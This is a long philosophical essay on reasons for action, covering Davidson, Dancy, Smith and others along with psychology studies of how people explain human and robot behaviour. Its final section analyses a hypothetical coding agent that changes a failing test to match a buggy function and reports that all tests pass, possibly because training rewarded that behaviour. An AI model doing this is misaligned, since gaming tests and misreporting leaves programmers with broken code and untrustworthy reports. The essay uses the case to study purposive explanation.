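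Both answers work well as long as Al is honest with himself. Suppose instead that he thinks only of his schedule, but would have gone back to bed if he had heard that the neighbour was away. Many of us would say that he is mowing for revenge and won't admit it. Kietzmann supplements Anscombe's answer with a requirement from the Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright that a reason fit the agent's character and life history as well as his understanding of himself. But if Al has a long record of grudges, neither reason meets both conditions, because his view of himself supports convenience and his history supports revenge. Character can also mislead, since a forgiving man may act out of spite one morning.

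Sehon thinks that explanations by reasons are purposive and that we can't reduce them to causal ones. For example, Al mows *in order to* get the job done at a convenient time. Mele also accepts this description, but he analyses it causally. On his analysis, Al mows in order to achieve something if his desire for it and his belief that mowing will achieve it together cause him to mow. Sehon rejects this analysis and says that we find a person's purpose by making the best sense we can of what he does. We look for a goal that the behaviour is well suited to achieving, and for the most valuable goal it could serve, given what we know about his attitudes and circumstances. Löhrer builds on this with a value-based account, on which we explain an action by the value that the agent was trying to realise.

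Finishing a chore at a good time is a better goal than spiting a neighbour, so this method seems always to lead us to conclude that Al is mowing for convenience, even on a morning when he is doing it out of spite. Löhrer guards against such mistakes by requiring an interpretation to fit the rest of what we know about a person, including what she would have done if things had been different. If Sally presses a key on her laptop and deletes a philosophy paper that she has to submit immediately, we might be able to think of some valuable goal that deleting it would serve. But people who know that the paper mattered to her and that she isn't impulsive do better to conclude that she pressed the wrong key. Similarly, if Al would have stayed in bed with the neighbour away, we can use the method to conclude that he is mowing for revenge.

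We have the right answer, but we reached it by asking what Al would have done, and a causalist would ask the same question. Asking it doesn't always reveal which reason he acted on, either. Suppose Al is mowing for convenience, but his wish for revenge would have got him out of bed if the time had been inconvenient. Either reason alone would then have been enough for him to mow. A causalist can still say that convenience moved him, just as the stone that reaches a window first breaks it even if another stone is right behind.

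Löhrer considers a case in which Al's mowing serves two equally good goals equally well, and no other evidence shows which goal he mowed for. He replies that a causalist couldn't tell either, since causalists can't read minds. He is right about that, but a causalist can still hold that one of the reasons moved Al. If Löhrer wants to say the same, he has to rely on the fact that Al directed his mowing at one goal and not the other, since the goals are equally good. The value of a goal is then evidence about someone's reason, not what makes it his reason.

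### The climber

The causal theory has a problem, which Davidson himself pointed out. A climber wants to be rid of the man on the other end of her rope, and she believes she could do it by loosening her grip. This desire and belief unnerve her so much that her hand loosens. They cause the very movement that would satisfy the desire, but she does not drop him intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Causalists therefore add that a desire and belief must cause an action "in the right way", but Davidson thought it hopeless to spell this out in causal terms.

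Mele has tried to do so by imagining "Promethean" agents, whose brains contain a mechanism that passes a command on to the muscles only if an intention produced it directly. The mechanism blocks commands produced by nervousness, so a Promethean climber would keep hold of the rope. Löhrer objects that this excludes too much. An athlete's intention to do her best may excite her so much that she performs better than she could have calmly, and she is still acting intentionally. Mele could answer that the athlete's intention continues to control her movements while the excitement adds to their force, whereas the climber has lost control of her hand. That seems right, but control must then be explained, and this may be no easier than explaining "the right way".

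Drawing on Schueler and others, Löhrer argues that "in the right way" is a normative phrase with no place in a scientific account of causes. One event causes another or it doesn't, and a causal chain deviates only from a course somebody expected. But we can say what went wrong with the climber without mentioning anyone's expectations. If getting rid of the man had required a tighter grip, her hand would have loosened anyway, whereas a murderer would have tightened her grip. Löhrer uses facts of this kind to identify an agent's goal. Causalists could use them too, by requiring that the agent's desire and belief cause her movements in a way that keeps those movements suited to her goal. They would still have to describe such a process in detail, and Löhrer thinks all attempts so far have failed.

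The climber's case shows that a suitable desire and belief can cause what someone does without her doing it for a reason, but such causation may still be necessary for acting for a reason. Her case does not suggest that Al could mow for the sake of convenience if his interest in convenience did not help cause him to mow.

### Why reasons predict actions

Capraru grants that Ginet, Sehon and George Wilson, another defender of purposive explanation, have met Davidson's challenge, and offers a different argument for causalism. It depends on separating three claims that Davidson made together:

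- People's reasons cause their actions.
- Causation is what makes one of a person's reasons the reason she acted on.
- The concept of acting for a reason includes the concept of causation.

Someone could accept that reasons cause actions and reject the other two claims. Capraru mainly defends the causal claim, by asking why people so often do what they have reason to do. If Al's desires had no influence on his behaviour, it would be a remarkable coincidence that he so regularly does things that satisfy them. Capraru suggests that we overlook this because it is so familiar, just as children ask how cars move but seldom ask how animals do.

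Wilson held that it is a fundamental fact about agency that a person with no objective won't even try to do anything. That may be so, but calling it fundamental doesn't make the match between desires and actions less surprising. Capraru claims only to have shifted the burden of proof, and the argument does at least that. However, many opponents of Davidson could accept its conclusion. Löhrer says nobody would deny that an agent's intentions, or the brain states that go with them, help to cause intentional behaviour. Capraru reads Sehon as denying that reasons cause actions at all, but thinks Wilson may have been willing to accept that they do. Even if Al's beliefs and desires cause him to mow, his reason could still be that the morning is free.

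Perhaps the free morning itself belongs in the causal explanation. Dancy would deny this, partly because the considerations people act on can be false. He also asks whether the fact that one person owes another a favour could cause a body to move. Stout (2004), in *Internalising Practical Reasons*, answers this question with an analogy. Gravity pulls two bodies together, and the distance between them, though it doesn't pull anything, belongs in a causal explanation of how strong the pull is. Similarly, a person moves her own body, and the fact that she owes a favour can help to explain causally why she moves it as she does. Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, likewise holds that many everyday explanations of action are causal, though in a different sense from those of physics.

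If Stout is right, someone who cites a true consideration may already be giving a causal explanation. False considerations are harder to account for, and Stout discusses a football referee who blows the final whistle after 85 minutes, thinking that 90 have passed. The referee's rule is to blow the whistle after 90 minutes, leaving injury time aside. He has made a mistake, but he would not have made one if the rule were to blow the whistle when he *believes* that 90 minutes have passed. Stout concludes that the belief is an assumption the referee makes in applying the rule, not something to which he applies it, so mentioning the belief describes how he came to act and not what he took to favour acting. This gives beliefs a place in the causal explanation without making them reasons, which is close to Dancy's suggestion that they are enabling conditions.

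### Reasons as contents and actions as effects

A philosopher can agree with Dancy about what reasons are and with Davidson about what it takes to act on one. On this view, reasons are the contents of beliefs and desires, and to act for a reason is for those beliefs and desires to cause the action. Al's reason for mowing, that this morning is free, does not itself cause anything. He acts on it because his belief that the morning is free and his desire to mow this week cause him to mow, while his desire for revenge does not. So even if Dancy has shown that reasons are neither mental states nor causes, beliefs and desires may still explain actions, and explanations by reasons may still be causal.

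The combined view still has two problems. The content of Al's desire, that he mows this week, is his goal and not a consideration he acts on, because he doesn't take it to be the case until he has mowed. A defender could restrict the word "reason" to the contents of beliefs and call the contents of desires purposes. The climber is a bigger problem. Her belief and desire caused her hand to loosen, so on this view she loosened it for a reason, unless the defender can say what the right sort of causation is. But Davidson's view already faced this problem, so it gives no new ground for preferring Dancy's account.

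If the combined view is coherent, Dancy and Smith may disagree mainly about how to use the term "motivating reason", as Darwall suspects, and they could resolve that disagreement by using separate terms. Darwall adds that Dancy sometimes hides the agreement between them by describing his opponents as holding that "the reasons for which we act" are psychological states. Smith never says that the considerations an agent acts on are psychological states.

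James Lenman doubts that the dispute is largely verbal and thinks Dancy would doubt it too. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action*, he points out that Dancy discusses and rejects such attempts to reconcile the two views in *Practical Reality*. Dancy allows that actions may have causal explanations, but insists that these can't be psychological "except in other than a reason-specifying style". On this view, someone who traces Al's mowing to his beliefs and desires may be right about its causes, but she isn't specifying Al's reason. Lenman has shown that Dancy wouldn't accept the reconciliation, but it is less clear that Smith has to disagree with Dancy. Smith could say that he specifies a reason in his own sense of the word and not in Dancy's, and they would again be arguing about the word "reason".

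### Banning the word "reason"

Cunningham, in *The Matter of Motivating Reasons*, uses a method from the philosopher David Chalmers to try to settle whether the dispute is verbal. A dispute is verbal if two people agree about the facts and argue only because they disagree about what some word means. The test is whether they can still state a disagreement without using that word. Suppose Ted says that marriage is between a man and a woman, and Matt says that two men or two women can marry, but both think that same-sex couples deserve the same legal and moral treatment as other couples. If they can't use the word "marriage", they have nothing left to argue about.

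Cunningham bans the phrases "the reason" and "her reason" and considers Cassidy, who doesn't feel like meeting an acquaintance for dinner but intends to go because she promised. Both sides accept that her belief that she promised, together with a pro attitude towards keeping promises, causes her intention. They also agree that the promise is what she treats as favouring the dinner.

Whether the promise itself explains her intention doesn't divide the two sides. Some opponents of psychologism deny that considerations explain actions, because considerations can be false. It is also hard to say what sort of explanation is at issue without mentioning reasons. Error cases don't divide the two sides either. Everyone agrees that the traveller who has misread her watch is not responding to a fact about her flight, and that she is doing what a false belief makes seem worth doing. Cunningham concludes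 that both disputes look verbal.

Stopping there would be uncharitable, so Cunningham looks for a real disagreement in how people argue for psychologism. They often say that the mistaken traveller runs rationally and that anyone who acts rationally acts for a reason. They conclude that, since what she believes is false, her reason must be her believing it. Philosophers who think that a false consideration can be her reason often start the same way, but conclude that her reason is what she believes.

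An opponent can reply that the traveller is rational simply because her capacity for reasoning is working properly, whether or not she has a reason. Cunningham argues that to block this reply, both groups have to say that acting rationally consists in responding correctly to what makes it true that one rationally ought to act, and that this is one's reason. They must also hold that people whose minds are internally alike are equally rational in doing the same thing, whatever the world is like. Cunningham calls this combination of claims the Anaemic View, which has two versions. The name comes from Davidson's remark that there is a "somewhat anaemic" sense in which every explanation by reasons justifies the action.

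| | Structuralism | Subjectivism |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Those who say that the mistaken traveller's reason is her believing that the flight is about to leave | Those who say that her reason is what she believes, although it is false |
| Why she rationally ought to run | She means to catch the flight and thinks she must run to do so, so not intending to run would be incoherent | If her belief were true, she would have good reason to run |
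| What she responds to | Her own attitudes | What she believes about the flight |

Neither version uses the forbidden words, and both are open to dispute. Cunningham thinks both are false, because someone who responds to what makes an action rational must be aware of it as something that calls for the action. Rational people can control what they do by conscious reasoning, which requires considerations to reason from. If we ask Cassidy why she ought to go, she will think of her promise, not of the incoherence of staying at home. She also doesn't seem to have two obligations, one from the promise and another from believing she made it. Cunningham also objects on moral grounds that someone who visited an ailing relative partly because it would be incoherent not to would have what Bernard Williams called one thought too many.

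That objection would apply to the traveller if she had to think about coherence on her way to see her uncle, but it isn't clear that she does. While she runs, she has a view about what favours running and probably none about what makes it rational. When she learns that she had an hour to spare, she can say that running was rational although nothing about the flight favoured it. So she can distinguish what favours an action from what makes it rational. A structuralist could say that she responds to her attitudes by acting on them, without having to notice them. Cunningham would say that this makes her mistaken about her own rationality, but she isn't mistaken if she has no view about it.

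The argument also affects only people who reach psychologism in the way described. Davidson reached his view by asking what distinguishes the reason someone acts on from her other reasons, and Smith reached his by asking what it takes to have a goal. They may not have needed the premise that a mistaken person can't act rationally without a reason. Cunningham has found a real disagreement related to the dispute, but some philosophers on either side could ignore it.

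Another disagreement survives the ban more directly, because we can ask, without using the word "reason", whether Al's beliefs and desires cause him to mow. Davidson thought they do, and Sehon, as Capraru reads him, thinks they don't. Cunningham treats it as agreed that mental states cause actions, but Sehon would not agree. But this disagreement is about causation, not about whether reasons are states of mind. Someone who says that Al is mowing because the morning is free does not contradict someone who says that his beliefs and desires caused him to mow, unless one of them adds that the other is wrong.

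### What Mary expresses

Freitag (2024), in *Reasons and 'because'*, thinks that the dispute is about more than word choice, and that the way people give their reasons supports psychologism. When Mary says "I'm going to London because John is there", she is thinking about John, not herself. Dancy and Alvarez infer from remarks like this that her reason is a fact or supposed fact about John. Freitag agrees that she is thinking about John but rejects the inference, because he denies that she is asserting a connection between John's whereabouts and her trip.

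He argues for this by comparing Mary's remark with a real attempt to explain her own behaviour. Suppose Mary has been to a lecture on the brain and says that she is going to London because certain neurons fired. If she learns that they didn't fire, she will go on packing and look for another explanation. Now suppose that her friend Julie told her that John was in London, and she learns that Julie had mistaken someone else for him. She will unpack instead of looking for another explanation of why she is going. If she learns only that John has a double, she will become less willing to take trouble over the journey.

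Freitag concludes that Mary was expressing an intention and a belief, not offering a hypothesis about an intention she had found in herself. She used "because" to show that the intention rested on the belief. Since "because" connects the intention with the belief and not with John's whereabouts, Freitag thinks the reason she gave is her belief. When we report her reason, we have to mention the belief, because we can't express it for her.

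The comparison shows that Mary isn't speculating about the causes of her intention. But she may still be asserting that John's presence *favours* going. Freitag thinks the comparison rules this out too, because if she were asserting that, she would withdraw the claim but keep the intention. It is hard to see why she would keep it. If the only thing she took to favour the trip turns out to be false, she no longer sees any point in going, and a rational person in that position gives up the plan. Dancy can therefore explain equally well why she unpacks. He also agrees that her intention depends on her belief, since he regards the belief as an enabling condition.

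Freitag has a better argument about explanations that other people give. Suppose John is in London and wants to lure Mary there. He gets Julie to tell her that Joan is in London, without revealing that he is there too. Mary wants to see Joan, so she sets off. An acquaintance, Marty, can truthfully say that Mary is going to London because John is there, although she doesn't know he is. Marty's explanation would still be true if John were a scientific genius who controlled her neurons from London and she had no reason for going at all. A fact can therefore belong in a causal explanation of what someone does without being her reason. This matters for anyone who follows Stout in counting facts among the causal factors, because a fact can lead to an action by a deviant route, just as the climber's desire led to the loosening of her hand.

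Dancy can avoid this difficulty by choosing a different sentence. "Mary's reason for going is that John is there" is false if John has lured her with a lie about Joan, and it doesn't mention her beliefs. Freitag, following a suggestion by James Pryor, answers that the "is" in such sentences specifies the content of a reason, not what the reason is identical with. Mary's reason would be a belief, and "that John is there" would specify which one. Dancy takes the same words to name the reason itself. He and Freitag could agree about everything Mary thinks and about what made her pack, and still read the sentence differently.

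## How people explain behaviour in experiments

Dancy and Freitag both rely on what someone like Mary would say. Philosophers usually invent such remarks, but psychologists have collected thousands of real ones. If people could explain actions only with concepts such as belief and desire, that would give some support to the view that explanations of action are always psychological. If they often explain actions without those concepts, Dancy's normative account is closer to ordinary practice.

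### With and without "she thinks"

*F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior*, by the psychologist Bertram Malle (2000), sets out a scheme for classifying everyday explanations. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson 2007) illustrates the scheme's main distinction with a student called Anne. She studies all night because she wants to do well, and she is nervous about the results because she wants to do well. The same words give her reason for studying but only the cause of her nervousness. The scheme also separates reasons from their background. "Kim didn't vote because she is lazy" helps explain Kim's choice, but it doesn't imply that she saw her laziness as a reason to stay at home.

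A speaker can give the same reason with or without a word for a state of mind. They might say that a woman goes to a café "because she thinks they have the best cappuccino", or just "because they have the best cappuccino". Malle and his colleagues call the first version marked and the second unmarked. Desires can also be marked ("because she wants a cappuccino") or unmarked ("to have a cappuccino").

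In six studies, Malle and colleagues counted how often American students left out a mental word, such as "think" or "believe", when they gave a belief as a reason. The percentages below come from dividing the averages they reported.

| Source of the explanations | Participants | Unmarked, own actions | Unmarked, other people's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that students remembered giving | 139 | 83% | 30% |
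| Set behaviours, such as telling a lie | 221 | 89% | 69% |
| Recorded conversations | 76 | 87% | 71% |
| Surprising or puzzling actions, with strangers as the other people | 398 | 76% | 47% |
| A personal conflict, explained by the person involved and by a stranger | 46 pairs | 73% | 61% |
| A story from someone's life, explained by its teller and by a stranger | 15 pairs | 71% | 66% |

People therefore usually say "because my flight is leaving" about themselves, and often say "because her flight is leaving" about someone else. The difference between the two perspectives was not statistically reliable in either of the last two studies. When the researchers combined these six studies with three others, for a total of over 1,300 participants and 8,000 explanations, the difference was 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.62.

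Malle and his colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that someone who turns on a sprinkler because the plants are dry is thinking about the plants, not her own belief about them, so she mentions the plants. An observer has to think about what she believed. The second is that the wording conveys the speaker's attitude to her belief. "She turned on the sprinkler because she thought the plants were dry" suggests that they may not have been, while leaving out "she thought" suggests that the speaker agrees with her.

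The study of surprising actions gives both explanations some support. Observers who saw the action left out the mental word as readily as people explaining their own actions, while those who had only heard about it tended to include the word. An observer who was there can see for herself whether the plants are dry. But this comparison involved only 14 observers. Knowing the person well made no reliable difference to the wording.

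The researchers also asked some observers to make the person they were describing look good. These observers added "she thought" more often, even though leaving it out could have endorsed her beliefs, and the average number of marked beliefs rose from 0.39 to 0.86. Malle and his colleagues suggest that saying what someone thought can also help to justify what she did. According to *Conceptual Structure and Social Functions of Behavior Explanations* (2000), people also change other features of their explanations to manage the impression they make, and listeners use those features to infer what the speaker is trying to achieve.

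### Whether leaving the word out only saves words

Malle and his colleagues argue that the marked and unmarked versions state the same hypothesis about why someone acted. In their example, someone says that Anne asked Ben to dinner because he had helped to paint her room, and then adds that she had no idea he had helped. We can't understand Ben's help as Anne's reason if she didn't know about it. Someone who leaves out "she knew" is taking her knowledge for granted, much as Davidson's sailor took it for granted that he wanted to stop the mainsail from backing.

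This shows that people who give unmarked explanations assume something about the agent's mind. It does not show that Anne's belief is her reason, since Dancy also thinks she must be aware of Ben's help to act on it. Malle and his colleagues themselves define reasons as the *contents* of mental states in light of which an agent forms an intention. On that definition, Anne's reason is that Ben helped her, as Dancy would say.

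Their boldest conclusion is that people are "mentalists", who explain behaviour mainly by mental states. Of all the explanations in their studies, 44 per cent gave the agent's reasons and another 23 per cent mentioned mental states as causes or as background. Only 5 per cent mentioned lasting character traits, which is good evidence against the idea that people explain behaviour mainly by character. But the coders counted "a project was due" as a belief reason, although it doesn't mention a belief. A follower of Dancy could argue from the same 44 per cent that people mostly explain actions by considerations and purposes.

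The studies also show which half of Davidson's belief-desire pair people mention. In the first study, students gave an average of 0.90 beliefs and 0.56 desires when they explained their own actions, and 0.32 beliefs and 0.74 desires when they explained other people's. The traveller will probably say that her flight is leaving, while a stranger watching her run will probably say that she wants to catch a plane.

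The researchers think this is partly because a stranger can often guess what someone wants from how she moves and what people generally do, but seldom knows what details she considered. In the study of personal conflicts, people explaining what a friend, partner or parent had done gave more beliefs than desires, while strangers explaining the same behaviour did the reverse. Philosophers are therefore likely to come up with considerations if they ask what the agent herself would say, and desires if they imagine an onlooker's explanation. An explanation that mentions only a belief or only a desire doesn't show that the agent lacked the other.

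### Infants and the needless detour

Adults who say "because it's raining" have the concept of belief whether or not they use it. Infants may not have it yet, so several experiments have tested how they understand actions. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) used habituation, in which experimenters show an infant the same event repeatedly until she loses interest, then change something and measure how long she looks. Longer looking suggests that she didn't expect what she saw.

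Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, describe an animation in which a small circle repeatedly approaches a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. After the experimenters remove the rectangle, the small circle jumps as before in some test events and goes straight to the large circle in others. Infants of nine and twelve months looked longer at the jump. They can't simply have been reacting to novelty, since they had seen the jump many times and the straight path was new.

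On Csibra and Gergely's account, the infants relate what the circle does to where it ends up and what stands in its way. The infants assume that an action makes sense if it is the best available way of reaching its goal. Jumping makes sense while the rectangle is there, but once it has gone, the straight path is better. An infant can work this out from the scene, without supposing that the circle wants to reach its goal or believes that the rectangle is solid. Csibra and Gergely compare two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" gives the result of crossing, while "It wanted to be on the other side" gives a state the chicken was in before it crossed. They think infants begin with the first kind of explanation.

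Some researchers read the results differently. "To get to the other side" may be short for "because it wanted to get to the other side", in which case the infants are ascribing a desire. Csibra and Gergely admit that they can't rule out that the infants ascribed mental states. Their group's 1995 paper presented the finding as evidence that infants can take the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. Beier and Carey (2013) cite the same paper as part of their evidence that infants under two reason about an agent's goals, perceptions and even knowledge or beliefs.

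A third possibility, which Csibra (2003) attributes to several theorists in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, is that infants identify goal-directed action by cues in its motion. In the original animation, the circle seemed to move by itself, which might have made it look alive. Csibra and Gergely report that infants reacted in much the same way in another study without any such cues. This makes it less likely that infants must recognise something as an animal or a person before they see it as having a goal, but it does not show whether they think the thing wants anything.

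Csibra and Gergely suggested another test using children with autism, who often have difficulty with tasks that require thinking about other people's minds. If understanding goals depends on ascribing mental states, these children should also have difficulty with the jumping circle. Nobody had run this test when they wrote, but they expected the children to succeed. Success would weaken the idea that the infants' explanations are shorthand for beliefs and desires, although the children might still be ascribing a desire to the circle, even if they have trouble ascribing beliefs to people.

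Csibra and Gergely also knew of no evidence that children under one year understand beliefs, and concluded from this that explanation by goals comes first. Their argument is weaker if Beier and Carey are right about what infants under two can do, although nine-month-olds could still be too young to understand beliefs.

### Children who explain by good reasons

The psychologist Josef Perner and the philosopher Johannes Roessler have made a related proposal about older children. On their view, young children explain an action by what there is objective reason to do. A three-year-old who sees the traveller running may think that it would be good for the traveller to catch her plane and that running is the way to do it, without thinking about the traveller's beliefs or desires. This explanation is close to Dancy's normative story, except that the child considers only what she herself takes to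 be true and worth achieving.

Perner and Roessler's proposal is meant to explain a well-known mistake in the standard false-belief task. A boy called Maxi leaves some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to another cupboard while he is away. When asked where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back, three-year-olds typically choose the cupboard where it is now. Children usually start answering correctly at about four or five. Maxi has good reason to go where the chocolate is, so the proposal predicts that a child who thinks only about good reasons will expect him to go there. A child who merely had no idea what beliefs are might just guess.

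But other accounts predict the same mistake. Csibra and Gergely discuss the suggestion that children understand beliefs but save effort by assuming that everyone sees the world as they do. That assumption works well until someone is wrong. We might learn more by showing children Maxi going to the empty cupboard and asking them why he went there. A child who was only saving effort could realise that he must have made a mistake. On Perner and Roessler's account, a child who doesn't understand belief should still be unable to explain it, because she knows of nothing that favours going there.

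The psychologist Phillips (2002) points to evidence that toddlers and preschoolers explain what people do by what they "want", "think" and "know". Early use of "want" is only a small problem for Perner and Roessler, because a child may say "he wants the chocolate" to state Maxi's goal. "Think" and "know" are harder to explain away, and a defender of their view would have to show that children first use these words without understanding that someone can act on a false belief.

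Perner and Roessler hold that older children succeed by seeing what reasons Maxi would have if things were as he takes them to be. If the chocolate were still in the first cupboard, he would have good reason to look there. Csibra and Gergely describe a similar change, in which children begin to make sense of an action by relating it to a fictional world. They compare this to the introduction of complex numbers, which let mathematicians take the square root of any real number. On this view, we don't have to think about someone's beliefs whenever she is right, just as mathematicians don't have to treat every real number as a complex one.

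If this is how children learn, people most need to appeal to belief when the agent is wrong, which is also where Dancy's account has the most trouble. Adults' choice of words fits this pattern, since they often add "she thinks" when they doubt that the agent is right. But the order in which children acquire concepts does not show which explanation is basic. Children learn about water long before hydrogen, even though water consists partly of hydrogen.

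### Explaining what robots do

Robots are a useful comparison because people can explain a robot's behaviour without being sure that it has a mind. In 2019 Maartje de Graaf and Malle compared how people explain robot and human behaviour. Thellman and de Graaf's *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* cites this study as part of the evidence that people spontaneously explain both in the same basic ways, including by beliefs and desires.

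Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, asked 180 people in Britain how they would expect a household robot to explain its actions. Each participant saw a picture of one of three robots: one that looked like a machine with an arm, one that was moderately human-like, or one that could almost pass for a person. They then explained ten actions, such as suggesting a nearby café. For all three robots, most explanations ascribed mental capacities to the robot, and such explanations were more common for the more human-like ones. Participants often ascribed perception, desire or thought to the robots, but rarely feelings or choices.

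The findings depend heavily on what the researchers counted as ascribing a mental capacity. They included "The fridge was empty", on the ground that the robot must have perceived the fridge, but not "It was a regular meal time", though both sentences just state facts about the household. We can say that a thermostat turned on the heating because the room was cold without thinking that the thermostat has a mind. Two coders working separately agreed fairly closely, which shows that they applied the scheme consistently but not that the people who wrote those sentences were thinking about the robot's mind.

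*Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) points out that a person can ascribe a mental state without putting it into words. Researchers therefore can't settle whether people ascribe mental states to a robot by counting only explanations that contain "thinks" or "wants". It would also help to know how people treat the robot.

Thellman and de Graaf report an experiment in which 155 participants watched a video of a person trying to deceive a robot called Pepper. While Pepper was looking away, the person moved a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one, as in the false-belief story about Maxi. Nineteen per cent of the participants explained what Pepper did next by its belief that the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf doubt that robots have beliefs about people's minds. But the participants who ascribed this belief were also less willing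 to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation, so the ascription seems to have been more than a manner of speaking. However, people who were already more suspicious might have been more likely both to ascribe the belief and to turn down the offers.

Even people who treat a robot in this way may not think that it really has beliefs. *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (Datteri, 2025) observes that few studies of robots aim to find out whether people believe that robots have minds. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) notes that whether people are right to ascribe beliefs to machines is a further question. If Pepper has no beliefs about deception, a fifth of the participants gave a false explanation, however natural it seemed to them. Explanations of human actions call for the same caution, since a way of explaining people can be universal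 and useful without being correct about why they act.

Psychologism would not follow, as Alvarez argued, even if experiments showed that nobody can explain an action without thinking of the agent's mind, and people were right about this. Buckareff and Zhu (2009) likewise distinguish the claim that reasons for action are psychological states from the claim that such states are a necessary part of any explanation by reasons. Such experiments would support only the second claim.

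## Purposes and reasons in artificial agents

An explanation of a machine's behavior by purposes or reasons is true only if the machine has what that explanation requires. A coding agent, for example, is a program built on a large language model that reads and edits files and runs commands until it has finished a task. A programmer tells one to make the tests pass. Tests are short programs that check other code, and one of hers fails because a function returns 11 when the test expects 12. The mistake is in the function, but the agent changes the test to expect 11 and reports that all the tests pass.

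The programmer might say that the agent wanted the tests to pass, or that it thought the test was wrong. An engineer might say only that training had made edits of this kind more likely. Both could be right, since training may be how the agent came to have a goal. Smith, Platts, Dancy and Stocker developed their views for people and animals, so applying those views to a coding agent is an inference.

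### What each explanation requires

A Humean explanation requires the agent to have states that play the roles of desire and belief. On Smith's dispositional conception, the agent desires that the tests pass only if it is disposed to make them pass by whatever means it takes to be available. If someone locks the test file, for example, it should edit the function instead. The agent also needs a state that works like a belief that editing the test will help, and that state should tend to disappear if the agent reruns the tests and they still fail.

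Smith ascribes primitive desires to sharks, so he could hardly deny that the agent has them just because it has no thoughts about what is good. On his later account, desiring something for its own sake also requires dispositions to feel, so if the agent feels nothing, it has at most part of such a desire.

A pure cognitivist can explain the action without a separate desire, but still needs an evaluation that guides behaviour. The agent would have to represent changing the test as the right or best thing to do, and change it for that reason. Writing "the best fix is to update the test" isn't enough, since the agent might produce that sentence only because programmers often do. If the evaluation guides the agent's behaviour, changing the evaluation should change what the agent does.

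AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgements as "where thought becomes practical", and holds that a machine must make them to be both generally intelligent and good. A Humean could agree and add that the machine must also want to act on them. In principle, engineers could investigate whether that desire is needed, as nobody could with the traveller, by altering only whatever carries the agent's evaluation. Even if the agent's behaviour changed accordingly, a Humean could say that training had given it a standing desire to do whatever it rates best.

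Dancy's kind of explanation requires an agent that can treat a consideration as favouring an act. A thermostat responds to the cold, but it doesn't treat the cold as favouring anything. Suppose the agent changed the test because it misread the documentation as giving 11 as the right answer. This is an error case, like that of the traveller who misread her watch, but the agent still acted on a claim about the code, not about itself. An agent that can treat considerations as favouring acts would restore the test on learning that the documentation gives 12. It would also give some weight to the programmer's instruction that nobody should touch the tests.

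Some philosophers object to autonomous weapons on the grounds that soldiers ought to kill only for the right reasons and a machine can't act for reasons at all. They argue that a machine has no beliefs or desires, which the Humean requires, and can't treat anything as a reason, which Dancy requires. According to Scanlon, treating something as a reason is having a belief-like attitude about what counts as one. Mark Schroeder has proposed instead that the consideration must be salient to the agent, who finds herself thinking about it when she thinks about the action.

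These philosophers had in mind weapons that had narrow abilities and couldn't hold a conversation. A coding agent comes closer to meeting Schroeder's condition because it can return repeatedly to the same consideration in the text it produces while working on an edit. Whether it meets the condition depends on whether producing such text counts as thinking about the consideration.

Stocker's work suggests that patterned conduct need not show a goal. His friend who visits without aiming at a result still has a motive, but an agent that regularly edits failing tests might have neither a goal nor a motive for doing so. Training might simply have strengthened this response, much as some people say "sorry" when they bump into a chair. As in the hospital case, we can compare the possibilities by changing the circumstances.

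| What changes | If its goal is that the tests pass | If its goal is the programmer's approval | If it edits failing tests by habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone locks the test file | It corrects the function | It corrects the function or reports the problem | It keeps trying to edit the test |
| The programmer says she will reject any edited test | It may edit the test anyway | It corrects the function | It edits the test |
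| She says she is about to delete the failing test | It leaves the test alone | It leaves the test alone | It edits the test |

An agent could also have several goals at once, or a goal in some settings and only a habit in others.

### Having a purpose without acting for reasons

Even an agent that passes such tests for having a goal might not be acting for reasons in Dancy's sense. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill, 2001) distinguishes actions that happen because they are in fact reasonable from actions that happen partly because the agent finds them reasonable. Suppose people see the last bus about to leave and start running. They might be running to reach the bus in time, or so that the driver will see them and wait. They probably have no view about which, and are just dismayed at the thought of missing it. Their running has a purpose, and there are reasons for it, but they aren't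 aware of those reasons as reasons.

Butterfill thinks that two groups of philosophers, whom he calls Teleologists and Mentalists, have each described one of these kinds of action and mistaken it for the only kind. Suppose Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. For a Mentalist such as Davidson, Sarah's liking lilies is Ashwin's reason because of what is in Ashwin's mind. For Ruth Millikan, a Teleologist, Sarah's liking lilies is among his reasons, roughly, if earlier gifts like this succeeded because people liked the flowers, and if those successes explain why he is buying lilies now.

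Butterfill doesn't discuss software, but Millikan's view seems to suit trained agents, because training reinforces what has succeeded. Suppose that during training the coding agent earned high marks for editing tests because the grader checked only whether they passed. On Millikan's view, the fact that graders check only this would be one of the reasons for the edit, even if nothing in the agent represents a grader. This would also explain what went wrong for the programmer, who cares whether the function works.

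Butterfill argues that purposes don't require awareness of reasons, citing experiments on rats by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. In his simplified description, a rat learns to press a lever for sugar solution. The experimenters then make the rat ill, which gives it an aversion to the solution, and keep it away from the solution until it recovers. If an association between the lever and the solution controlled the pressing, the aversion should reduce the pressing at once. Instead, the rat presses as vigorously as one that still likes sugar, and stops only after it has encountered the solution again. Butterfill concludes that the rat was pressing in order to get the solution and didn't yet know that it had become averse to sugar solution.

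A rat that pressed only out of habit would keep pressing after the illness, so the argument depends on how promptly the rat stops. A similar experiment on the coding agent would change what passing the tests achieves, and test whether the agent stops editing the tests as soon as it learns of the change.

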